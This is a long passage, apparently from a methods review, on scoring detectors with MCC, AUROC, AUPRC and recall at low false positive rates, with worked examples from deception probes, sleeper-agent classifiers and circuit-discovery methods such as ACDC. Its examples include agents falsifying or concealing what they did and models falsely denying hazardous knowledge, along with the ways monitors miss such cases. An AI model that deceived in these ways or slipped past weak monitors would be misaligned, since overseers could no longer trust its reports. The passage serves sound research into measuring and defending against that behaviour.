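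The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the labels and the verdicts, and uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 for random guessing. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because accuracy and F1 can be badly inflated on unbalanced data. The next table compares the measures for the example detector.

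| Base rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 92.5% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 92.5% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.8% |

Chicco and colleagues argue that MCC is also more reliable than balanced accuracy. MCC is high only when recall, specificity and precision are all high and most unflagged units are negative. A high balanced accuracy guarantees high recall and specificity, but only one of the other two conditions. In one of their examples, a classifier has 90,000 true positives, 10,000 false negatives, one false positive and nine true negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but only about one in 1,000 of the units it leaves unflagged is negative, and its MCC is 0.03.

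The main objection to MCC is that it changes with the base rate, as the table shows, and Chicco and colleagues concede this. They compare a classifier with 70% recall and 70% specificity, tested on data with 50% positives, with one that has 80% recall and 80% specificity, tested on data with 5% positives. The first has an MCC of 0.4 and the second 0.3, although the second would perform better on either dataset. They recommend J instead for comparisons between publications. They also warn that a low MCC does not necessarily mean a classifier is guessing. A classifier with 99% recall and 95% specificity has an MCC of only 0.14 at a base rate of 0.1%, but a unit it flags is 19 times as likely to be positive as a unit picked at random.

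Guesné and colleagues describe a case in which this would mislead someone who is trying to improve a model. A filter removes the cases that the model is not suited to, which raises its recall from 68% to 71% and its specificity from 85% to 89%. The filter also raises the base rate from 60% to 90%, and MCC drops from 0.52 to 0.38. They propose a balanced version, calculated as if half of the units were positive:

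balanced MCC = J / √(1 − (recall − specificity)²).

In their example, it rises from 0.54 to 0.61. But for the example detector it is 0.85 at every base rate, the same as J to two decimal places, so it no longer shows that most flags will be false when positives are rare.

MCC is therefore a reasonable summary when the test data have the same base rate as the data people will use the detector on, and balanced accuracy is better for comparing detectors tested at different base rates. Neither can replace recall, specificity, the base rate and the number of units, because a reader can't recover the two error rates from either one alone. Guesné and colleagues show that these figures together determine all four counts, so a reader who has them can calculate every measure in this section.

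## AUROC and what it leaves out

Recall, specificity and the measures calculated from them describe a detector at one threshold, while AUROC measures the quality of its scores across all thresholds.

### An ROC curve built by hand

Suppose a probe scores seven prompts. The three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four negatives score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold above 0.9, the probe flags nothing, so recall and the false positive rate (FPR) are both zero. Lowering the threshold past each score in turn flags one more prompt. Each flagged positive raises recall by a third, and each flagged negative raises the FPR by a quarter.

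| Score passed | Label | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Positive | 33% | 0% |
| 0.8 | Negative | 33% | 25% |
| 0.7 | Positive | 67% | 25% |
| 0.5 | Negative | 67% | 50% |
| 0.4 | Positive | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Negative | 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | Negative | 100% | 100% |

Plotting recall against the FPR gives the ROC curve, a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each positive is a step up and each negative a step to the right. Under each step to the right is a strip a quarter wide, and the four strips have heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The area under the curve is therefore

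AUROC = 1/4 × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a positive with a negative. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives, the one at 0.7 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two, so 9 of the 12 pairs are in the right order. The two methods agree because the height of each strip is the share of positives that outscore that negative. Statisticians call the number of correctly ordered pairs the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, so

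AUROC = *U* / (number of positives × number of negatives) = 9 / 12 = 0.75.

AUROC depends on how ties are counted. If the negative at 0.8 had scored 0.7 instead, it would tie with a positive. Both would pass the threshold at once, so the curve would rise diagonally and the pair would count as half, giving 9.5 / 12 = 0.79. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, note that some plotting tools draw the lower bound instead, which counts the tied pair as wrong and gives 0.75. The choice matters a lot for SAE features because they are zero on most inputs. A feature that is active on 60% of positives and no negatives has an AUROC of 0.80 if ties count as half, but 0.60 if they count as errors.

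### What AUROC adds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose it partly for this reason. Their logistic regression probes give scores centred on zero. Their "mass-mean" probes measure how far an activation lies along the direction from the average negative activation to the average positive one, and these raw scores are not centred on zero, so no single threshold would be fair to both types.

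AUROC also stays the same when the base rate changes, as long as each class keeps the same mix of cases. If we add a copy of each negative to the seven prompts, 18 of 24 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is still 0.75, but precision at a threshold of 0.6 falls from 2/3 to 2/4. Replacing the negatives with harder ones would lower AUROC, just as it lowers specificity.

### How a high AUROC can hide low recall

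AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates (FPRs) from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. FPRs below 1% therefore contribute at most 0.01 to it. A detector that found no positives until its FPR reached 1%, and all of them after that, would have an AUROC of 0.99. If one unit in 1,000 is positive, even perfect recall at an FPR of 1% gives a precision of only 9%, so the useful part of the curve lies below that FPR.

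The deception probes in *AgentDecept* show how much can happen in that narrow range. One probe targets falsification, an explicit false claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts. The agents were Gemini models, whose activations are not public, so the probe scored the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read their transcripts. Each trajectory's score was the highest score on any token of the agent's text. The test included 37 positive and 295 negative trajectories. A combined detector flags a trajectory if any of its three probes, for falsification, concealment and evasive wording, flags it.

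| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 2% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe has a near-perfect AUROC of 0.979, but it detects only 7 of the 37 positive trajectories at an FPR of 1%, and 21 at 2%.

The FPR and recall cannot go into the precision formula together, because the FPR is a share of neutral turns and recall is a share of trajectories. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns, and one flagged turn flags the whole trajectory. If false alarms fell on turns independently, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of the negative trajectories, or 44 of the 295. With 7 true positives, precision would be 14%. Treating the 1% as a rate per trajectory would wrongly give 3 false positives and a precision of 70%.

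The AUROC narrows this range, assuming it was computed from the 37 positive and 295 negative trajectories. Let *f* be the unknown FPR per trajectory at the strictest threshold. Recall is at most 18.9% at every FPR below *f*, so the area above the curve is at least 0.811 × *f*. That area is only 0.021, so *f* is at most 2.6%, or 7 negative trajectories. Precision on this test set would then be at least 50%, and the false alarms would have to be concentrated in a few trajectories or in the neutral turns of deceptive ones. Reporting the FPR per trajectory would make this calculation unnecessary.

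Bajwa and Poesio found low recall at more modest AUROCs. They trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each training pair contained the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. On new pairs of the same kind, four of the five probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996. The next table gives the probes' results on two other datasets combined.

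| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over tokens | 0.722 | 7.5% |
| Mass-mean, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting of tokens | 0.685 | 5.5% |
| Mass-mean, average over tokens | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 2.3% |

The best probe has a recall of about 7.5%, compared with 1% for flagging at random, so it still misses more than 92% of the deceptive examples. The size of the model may be part of the reason, because an earlier team's probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.964 on the larger of the two datasets.

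The order of the probes also depends on the measure. The last-token mass-mean probe is second by AUROC but third by recall. This reversal may be due to chance, because the combined data contain 398 honest examples, so an FPR of 1% allows only three false positives.

Two probes for high-stakes conversations, tested on 500 negatives similar to the training data, have nearly the same AUROC (0.962 and 0.968). But at a false positive rate of 1%, one finds 39.8% of the positives and the other finds 68.4%.

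Bajwa and Poesio defend AUROC by arguing, correctly, that the ranking is what matters in monitoring. But AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, and people who monitor a model usually act only on the top of it.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when it is set to catch nearly every error. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect when a language model calls a software tool incorrectly. AUROC was above 0.80 for most models and layers. But to catch 90% of the errors, probes on the later layers of models with 70 billion parameters had to flag about 34% of the correct calls. For models with about 8 billion parameters, the figure was between 50% and 60%. If 10% of calls were wrong, precision would be about 23% for the larger models and 14% to 17% for the smaller ones. Such a probe might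 be unusable for someone who must check every flag by hand.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Privacy researchers have already made this argument about membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is practically useless. AUROC doesn't reveal the danger either, because an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and ranks everything else at random has an AUROC of about 0.50.

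They demonstrated the problem with a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's loss, its error on the example, is low. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 images and held back another 25,000 as negatives. The attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. At every FPR below 20%, its recall was no better than chance. The attack was good at recognising non-members, since it was right about all of the 1% of images with the highest loss.

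Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall at a fixed low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They prefer this to precision because the base rate of members, the examples the model was trained on, is often unknown. They also designed an attack for low FPRs. It trains some models with a given example and some without, then tests which group better explains the target model's loss on that example. At low FPRs, it found members ten times as often as earlier attacks.

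They also recommend drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On a linear axis, the range of FPRs from 0.1% to 1% takes up less than 1% of the width. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, it takes up a fifth, as much as the range from 10% to 100%. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends the same kind of plot and suggests also comparing attacks by their precision at a fixed recall.

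A partial area is a compromise between the full area and a single point. It includes only the area under the curve up to some low FPR. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average recall there. For the seven prompts, the area up to an FPR of 25% is 1/12, and dividing by 1/4 gives an average recall of 33%, although the full AUROC is 0.75. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports a partial area beside recall at a low FPR, arguing that the partial area is more stable, and treats the full AUROC as supplementary.

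All of these remedies need many negatives. An FPR of 0.1% means one false positive among 1,000 negatives, so a test set with fewer than 1,000 cannot measure it. Bajwa and Poesio leave recall at 1% FPR blank for any dataset with fewer than 100 negatives. One of their two new deception datasets has only 27 honest examples, so a single false positive gives an FPR of 3.7%. Four of the five probes have an AUROC above 0.95 on it, but it has too few honest examples to show whether they would work at a strict threshold.

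*PSA*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, urges them to follow the privacy researchers' example. Its author, who has a background in privacy research, was responding to an Anthropic post about classifiers that detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when they encounter a trigger. The classifiers had AUROCs between about 97% and 99%, so Anthropic's graphs also zoomed in on FPRs from 0% to 5%. Readers could use these graphs to estimate recall at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%, which makes it hard to show that a new probe is better. The author asks researchers to report recall at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. One reply supplied both for the sleeper-agent classifiers.

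The analogy with privacy is only partial, because a privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people with certainty, even if its recall is tiny. A safety monitor that catches 2% of deceptive runs has mostly failed, however few false alarms it raises. Monitors need a low FPR because misbehaviour is rare and someone has to check the flags, but they also need high recall at that FPR, so it helps to report several points on the ROC curve. The falsification probe's recall rises from 18.9% at 1% FPR to 100% at 5% FPR, and either figure alone would be misleading.

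### Testing whether a signal exists

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) agree that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives, but they keep AUROC as their main measure because they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish lies from honest answers at all. They leave strict thresholds to future work.

One of their results shows the advantage of this choice. They trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on others, including cases where a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. On these cases, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at the shallower of two layers in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, so an honest answer scored higher than a lie in about 86% of pairs. The probe's scores did separate lies from honest answers, but in the wrong direction. Recall at an FPR of 1% would hardly have distinguished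 this probe from one with no information, because it would have been near zero for the first and about 1% for the second.

AUROC also helped to expose bad thresholds. Moustafa and colleagues report recall at a default threshold of 0.5, where one mass-mean probe caught 90% of the lies in a dataset. Its AUROC was only 0.44, which means it must also have flagged at least half of the honest answers. Recall can't fall as the FPR increases, so 90% recall at a lower FPR would have given an AUROC above 0.44. On another dataset, a mass-mean probe had an AUROC of 0.62 but caught none of the lies at the default threshold. Its scores contained some information about which answers were lies, but the threshold was too high to use it.

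An AUROC near 0.5 is weak evidence that no signal exists. The imaginary attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty has an AUROC near 0.5, and so would a probe that detected one rare kind of lie perfectly but scored all other lies no differently from true statements. Before concluding that activations contain no trace of lying, a researcher should also check whether the highest scores belong mostly to lies.

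### The dispute over precision–recall curves

Another response to rare positives is to plot precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area under this curve, AUPRC, is usually estimated by averaging the precision at the score of each positive. For the seven prompts, precision is 1/1 at the first positive, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, so AUPRC is about 0.76. Adding a second copy of every negative lowers AUPRC to 0.64 but leaves AUROC at 0.75.

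Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision-recall curve for data with few positives. In their example, recall and specificity stay at 60%, but precision falls from 60% to 33% when the share of positives falls from a half to a quarter. They argue that readers of an ROC plot tend to misinterpret specificity and become too optimistic, whereas precision directly gives the share of future flags that will be right. Precision does this only if future data have the same base rate as the test data.

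The two curves contain the same information once the base rate is known, because each point on one corresponds to a point on the other. The areas under them can still favour different detectors. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the common claim that AUPRC is the better way to compare models whenever positives are rare. They show that, for scores without ties,

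AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(*t*) / flagged(*t*)].

Both averages run over the scores *t* of the positives, and flagged(*t*) is the share of all units that the detector flags at threshold *t*. This share is small at high thresholds, so dividing by it makes a false positive there count for more, and AUROC does not include this weighting.

The seven prompts include two pairs in which a negative ranks just above a positive. Correcting the order of either pair raises AUROC by the same amount, but correcting the higher-scoring pair raises AUPRC more.

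| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Swap the negative at 0.8 with the positive at 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Swap the negative at 0.5 with the positive at 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

McDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any dataset without ties, whatever its base rate, so the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and only the top of the list will be used, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend AUROC when missed positives would do more harm, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the detector.

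They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC helped the first group much more, and in a more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the second group. The effect was mild and mixed on real data, where the groups' base rates were closer. For deception probes, choosing by AUPRC might improve detection of a common kind of lie and neglect a rare one.

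The claim they dispute has spread with little support. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Their proof doesn't really contradict Saito and Rehmsmeier, who mainly ask which plot gives readers a realistic picture of a finished classifier. McDermott and colleagues ask which single number should decide between models, and they accept that a high AUROC can give readers a false impression when positives are rare. The two questions are closer in practice than the proof suggests, because when positives are rare, a team with limited time usually has to set a high threshold, and then the high-scoring mistakes are the ones that matter.

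Yeats and colleagues report both areas, but divide AUPRC by the base rate π to compare models with different error rates. This ratio has the same drawback as lift, because it cannot exceed 1/π. The maximum is 11.4 for one of their larger models, which gets 8.8% of its tool calls wrong, and 6.1 for one of the smaller models, which gets 16.4% wrong. Part of the larger models' advantage on this measure may therefore come from their lower error rates, although their probes also have an AUROC about 0.06 higher on average.

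*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) bases the choice of measure on the decision people will make with the scores. It recommends AUROC or AUPRC when the number of flags is limited but the exact threshold is uncertain. If a team knows it can read exactly 50 trajectories a day, precision and recall among the 50 highest scores are better. When decisions are independent and the threshold is uncertain, the paper recommends measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. AUROC cannot replace the Brier score because it depends only on the ranking, which would stay the same if every predicted probability were halved.

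## Two published detectors read with every measure

*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 for a detector that predicts, early in a language model's training, which SAE features will last. It also gives the detector's precision at four thresholds, from which the other measures can be calculated. By contrast, ACDC, the circuit-discovery method from Conmy and colleagues, had perfect precision but much lower recall in one well-known result.

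### Predicting which features will last

Stecher and colleagues trained SAEs on two Pythia models at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They trained each SAE from scratch, so they had to match features from one checkpoint to the next. They correlated the features' activity on the same 20,000 tokens and accepted a match only if the correlation was at least 0.5. They call a feature a "persistent carrier" if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

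Pythia-160M has 51 carriers. Suppressing them all at once raised the model's loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar group of less persistent features, although the confidence intervals overlap. If carriers matter this much, recognising them early would be useful.

Each unit in the test is a feature that is active at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Of these 3,198 features, 37 became carriers, so the base rate is 1.2%. The other 14 carriers appeared later and are not part of the test.

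The detector is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of six properties of a feature by a weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. Stecher and colleagues describe the six properties in two ways. One list consists of

- the share of tokens on which the feature is active (its firing breadth),
- its maximum activation,
- its mean activation when active,
- the variance of its activation when active,
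- its Containment Index, which reflects how many narrower features are active mostly where this one is, and
- a yes-or-no flag for an index of at least 10.

The table of fitted weights instead lists firing-pattern entropy, the Containment Index, activation strength, cross-layer reach, activation rank within the layer, and lifespan so far. Anyone rebuilding the detector would have to find out which list is right. Both lists suggest that features active in many contexts early on tend to last. Entropy has the largest weight, +0.71, so an increase of one standard deviation doubles the odds of persistence if the other properties stay the same. The other five properties add fairly little to the performance the detector gets from entropy alone.

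Stecher and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to test the detector on features outside its training data. They divided the features into five groups, fitted the regression to four and scored the fifth, repeating this until each group had been scored once. With 37 positives, a test group has only seven or eight on average. AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across the groups. For the larger model, Pythia-410M, AUROC was 0.83 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.92.

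A second check leaves out one layer at a time, to see whether the detector has merely learned which layers contain more carriers. AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 on the four omitted layers, which suggests that it hasn't. But the 0.76 for layer 11 is puzzling, because AUROC is undefined for a layer with no positives, and all 37 positives are in the other three layers (22, 11 and 4). Either Stecher and colleagues used a different label for this check, or one of the figures is wrong.

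### The same ranking at four thresholds

Stecher and colleagues ranked the features by predicted probability and calculated precision among the top 37, 74, 185 and 370. They state that four of the top 37 are carriers. The other counts in the next table are inferred from rounded percentages, but only one whole number fits each. For example, a precision of 6.8% among 74 features means five carriers, because four would give 5.4% and six would give 8.1%. The remaining columns follow from the 37 positives and 3,161 negatives.

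| Features flagged | Carriers found | Precision | Lift | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% | 9.3 | 10.8% | 99.0% | 55% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% | 5.8 | 13.5% | 97.8% | 56% |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% | 5.1 | 29.7% | 94.5% | 62% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% | 4.0 | 45.9% | 88.8% | 67% |

Precision and recall are the same in the first row because the number of flags equals the number of positives, so both are 4/37.

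The first row has the highest precision and the highest F1 (0.11), while the last row has the highest balanced accuracy and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (0.12).

Stecher and colleagues recommend the first row for choosing features to examine during training, which is reasonable for someone who has time to look at only 37 features. The detector's list contains four carriers, while a random 37 would contain 0.4 on average, though a count this small has a wide margin of error. But Stecher and colleagues also claim that future carriers are already predictable at step 1,000, and recall is a better test of that. The detector misses 33 of the 37 carriers present at that step and 47 of the 51 in the finished model.

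The 99.0% specificity in the first row is no evidence that the detector works. There are so many negatives that flagging 37 features, all wrongly, would still give a specificity of 98.8%.

Balanced accuracy rises down the table because each extra batch of flags contains a larger share of carriers than the base rate. Even the last batch does, with six carriers among 185 features (3.2%). Balanced accuracy might therefore rise further if the detector flagged more than 370 features, even though more than 95% of its flags would be wrong.

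The choice of row can depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 8 times as bad, flagging nothing does the least harm. The first row is best when a miss is between about 8 and 20 times as bad, the third between 20 and 30, and the fourth above 30. The second row is never best, because it finds only one more carrier than the first and adds 36 false alarms.

These figures are a fair test only if the ranking uses the probabilities from cross-validation. If the ranking comes from a regression fitted to all 3,198 features, the precisions are probably somewhat too high.

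They also depend on a strict definition of lasting. Stecher and colleagues report that 43% of the features in the top quarter by entropy at step 1,000 survived to the end of training. That quarter contains about 800 features, so about 340 survived, nine times the number of carriers. Carriers must therefore meet some further condition, and one passage suggests that they also need a high Containment Index. If survival alone were the target, flagging that whole quarter would give a precision of 43%.

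### What "4 of 5 cases" means

Stecher and colleagues write in their abstract that firing patterns distinguish future carriers from non-carriers "in 4 of 5 cases". This figure is the AUROC of 0.80, and each case is a pair of one carrier and one non-carrier. There are 37 × 3,161 = 116,957 such pairs, and the detector ranks the carrier higher in about 93,600 of them. The introduction mentions "pairwise comparisons", but the abstract doesn't.

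At best, about one in nine of the detector's flags is right, and even with 370 flags it finds fewer than half of the 37 carriers. Someone who read only the abstract could easily think, mistakenly, that the detector is right about four features in five, or might conclude that it finds four carriers in five. An accuracy of 80% would mean about 640 wrong verdicts, whereas flagging nothing produces 37.

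Most of this AUROC comes from thresholds that would be useless for making a short list. If we join the four points in the table with straight lines, the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 11% is only about 0.03, out of a possible 0.11. For the total area to reach 0.80, recall must average about 87% across the remaining false positive rates. The detector is therefore much better at recognising many of the features that will not last than at picking out the few that will.

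### The 68 edges that ACDC kept

Conmy and colleagues report that all 68 edges ACDC kept on the task of completing a year had been found earlier by hand, which amounts to a claim of perfect precision. This is striking at a base rate of 0.8%, where the lift of about 126 is the highest possible.

But if all 68 edges belong to the 262-edge reference circuit, ACDC missed the other 194, so its recall is only 68/262 = 26% and its balanced accuracy is 63%.

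The full hand-made circuit had more than 262 connections. It included every connection from earlier layers to one kind of input on certain attention heads. These would have made up more than half of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only some of them. Against the full circuit, ACDC's recall would be lower than 26%.

They also report that ACDC rediscovered all five types of component in the circuit. Recall is therefore 100% for component types and 26% for edges. The figures differ because a method can find a type of component without finding all of its connections. The 68 edges might be enough for a researcher who wants an outline of how the model compares years, but disabling the circuit, or claiming that nothing else contributes, would require the other 194 as well.

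ACDC produced no false positives, which is hard to achieve, since even a specificity of 99% would result in about 327 false edges. The next table compares ACDC's result with two hypothetical ones.

| | True edges | False edges | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC's reported result | 68 | 0 | 100% | 26% | 100% | 63.0% |
| Same recall, lower specificity | 68 | 327 | 17% | 26% | 99% | 62.5% |
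| Full recall, lower specificity | 262 | 327 | 44% | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |

Adding 327 false edges to ACDC's result reduces precision from 100% to 17% but balanced accuracy by only half a percentage point, so a reader who checked only balanced accuracy would hardly notice that most of the circuit was now wrong. Judging by precision alone, however, they would prefer ACDC's 68 edges to the circuit in the last row, which contains everything they were looking for.

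### Why Conmy and colleagues drew ROC curves

Conmy and colleagues tested whether each method finds the part of the network that carries out the task and whether it leaves out everything else. They measured the first with the true positive rate and the second with the false positive rate, running each method at many settings to trace a curve.

ACDC looks worse on these curves than it does from the 68 edges. On the year task, its AUROC was 0.853 with its normal criterion, the change in all of the model's output probabilities. But the run that produced the 68 edges used a different criterion, the difference in probability between correct and incorrect years. With that criterion, AUROC was 0.461, or 0.491 when ACDC replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt.

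These values below 0.5 may come largely from how Conmy and colleagues drew the curve, rather than from a reversed ranking. They used pessimistic segments, which keep recall flat until the next measured point. With these segments, a point with 26% recall and no false positives guarantees an area of only 0.26. If a straight line joined the same point to the top right corner, the area would be 0.63, equal to the balanced accuracy.

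The choice of replacement value mattered even more in tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so that the correct circuit is certain. On one model that reverses lists, ACDC's AUROC was 0.20 with values from corrupted prompts and 1.00 with zeros. On the year task with the normal criterion, zeros reduced AUROC from 0.853 to 0.701. No setting was best everywhere, so a researcher who applies ACDC to a new task can't assume it will perform as well as in the best published run.

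### Doubts about the reference circuits

One reason to doubt the hand-made circuits is that they probably include edges that don't matter. Earlier researchers had drawn arrows between groups of attention heads, and Conmy and colleagues turned each arrow into edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next. This gave the circuit for completing a name 1,041 edges.

The reference circuit for names also doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour. Before conversion to probabilities, the full model's score for the correct name is 4.11 higher than its score for the wrong one. With only the circuit intact, the difference is 3.24.

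In another task, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. ACDC returned an attention head that was missing from the original hand-made circuit, and the researchers who made the circuit later added that head to improve its performance. ACDC also left out two heads that were in the circuit but turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts. Using the original circuit as the reference would have counted the first head as a false positive and the other two as misses, although ACDC was right about all three.

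Some of ACDC's misses are real, however, and follow a pattern. The circuit for names includes "negative" heads, which make the correct answer less likely. ACDC found these heads only at very low thresholds, where it also returned many heads that the earlier work had not documented. When Conmy and colleagues used the difference in scores as the criterion, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold. Overall recall can therefore look acceptable while recall on one kind of component is zero.

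### Scoring at every threshold

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* avoids doubtful references by using small transformers with known circuits. Their designers compile a program into a transformer, then train a second transformer to carry out the same computation with more natural weights. The test set contains 16 such models, and the median circuit has 5.7% of its model's edges.

The main new method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), is a neural network trained on 25 models whose circuits are known. It predicts which edges belong to the circuit of a model it was not trained on. The paper compares it with ACDC and several other methods that analyze each model from scratch. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between a corrupted input and the normal one. PGExplainer, which the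 paper adapts from research on graph networks, learns which edges it can remove without changing the model's output.

In the main evaluation, each method returns circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and straight lines join the resulting points on the ROC curve. An appendix instead uses every distinct score as a threshold or, for ACDC, all 16 available settings. The table gives medians over the 16 models. The last two columns are for circuits with no more edges than the true circuit.

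| Method | AUROC, ten sizes | AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | above 0.950 | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| PGExplainer | 0.950 | 0.887 | 50% | 49% |
| GCL | 0.946 | 0.945 | 53% | 46% |
| EAP | below 0.946 | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| ACDC | below 0.946 | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |

With ten sizes, EAP-IG ranks first and ACDC ranks below GCL. With all thresholds, ACDC ranks first and PGExplainer falls from second to last among these five methods.

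One possible reason is that the ten sizes leave large gaps, since the last three are 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Suppose a method finds 90% of a circuit in the top half of its ranking and puts the rest of the circuit at the bottom. Its recall stays at 90% almost until the end, but a straight line between the last two sizes rises steadily to 100%, which adds about 0.025 to the area. If a method instead finds the missing edges just after one of the ten sizes, the straight line makes the area too small.

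The paper's main evaluation uses the ten sizes so that every method has to produce circuits of the same sizes. This is sensible, but when the order of the methods depends on where the points are, small differences in AUROC are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Precision and recall at the true circuit's size are more informative for someone who wants a circuit to study. GCL has an AUROC of about 0.95, but it recovers less than half of the true edges, and almost half of the edges it returns are false. ACDC has higher precision and recall, despite its lower AUROC in the main evaluation.

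The paper's central idea is that it helps to let neighbouring edges exchange information inside the network, and this idea looks less useful in the main evaluation than by the other measures. Without the exchange, GCL's AUROC falls only from 0.946 to 0.926 in the main evaluation. With all thresholds, for which cross-validation selected a different version of GCL, AUROC falls from 0.945 to 0.858. At the true circuit's size, precision falls from 53% to 38% and recall from 46% to 30%.

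None of these measures shows whether a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Subnetwork Probing, another method in the comparison, learns which edges the model needs to keep its behaviour. It has about the same AUROC as GCL in the main evaluation but preserves the model's behaviour much better. A circuit can preserve that behaviour without containing all of the known edges, so these measures may penalise a method for leaving out edges that its circuit doesn't need.

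### Attention heads instead of edges

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores attention heads instead of edges when comparing its method with hand-made circuits. The method adds noise to the output of every head at once and learns how much it can add to each one while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. The heads to which it can add only a little noise go into the circuit. Measured by the ROC curve, the method did better than ACDC and two others on the name-completion task, but worse than ACDC on the year-completion task.

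These curves can't be compared with curves for edges, even for the same task in the same network. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and 26 of them are in the circuit for names, so the base rate is 18%, compared with 3.2% for edges. A detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity would have a precision of 80% on heads and 37% on edges.

For the same reason, perfect precision is less impressive on heads. In one run on this task, ACDC returned nine heads, all in the reference circuit. Its precision was 100% and its recall was 35%, similar to its result on edges for the year task. But the lift was only 5.5, compared with 126 for the 68 edges.

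AUROC can also change with the unit, because a different unit means different positives and negatives. Conmy and colleagues scored three methods on edges and on heads and other nodes. On names, the AUROC of a method that ranks components by importance fell from 0.789 for edges to 0.668 for nodes, while ACDC's rose slightly, from 0.869 to 0.880. They considered the node comparison fairer to two of the methods, including the one whose score fell, because those two choose nodes and then keep all the edges between them.

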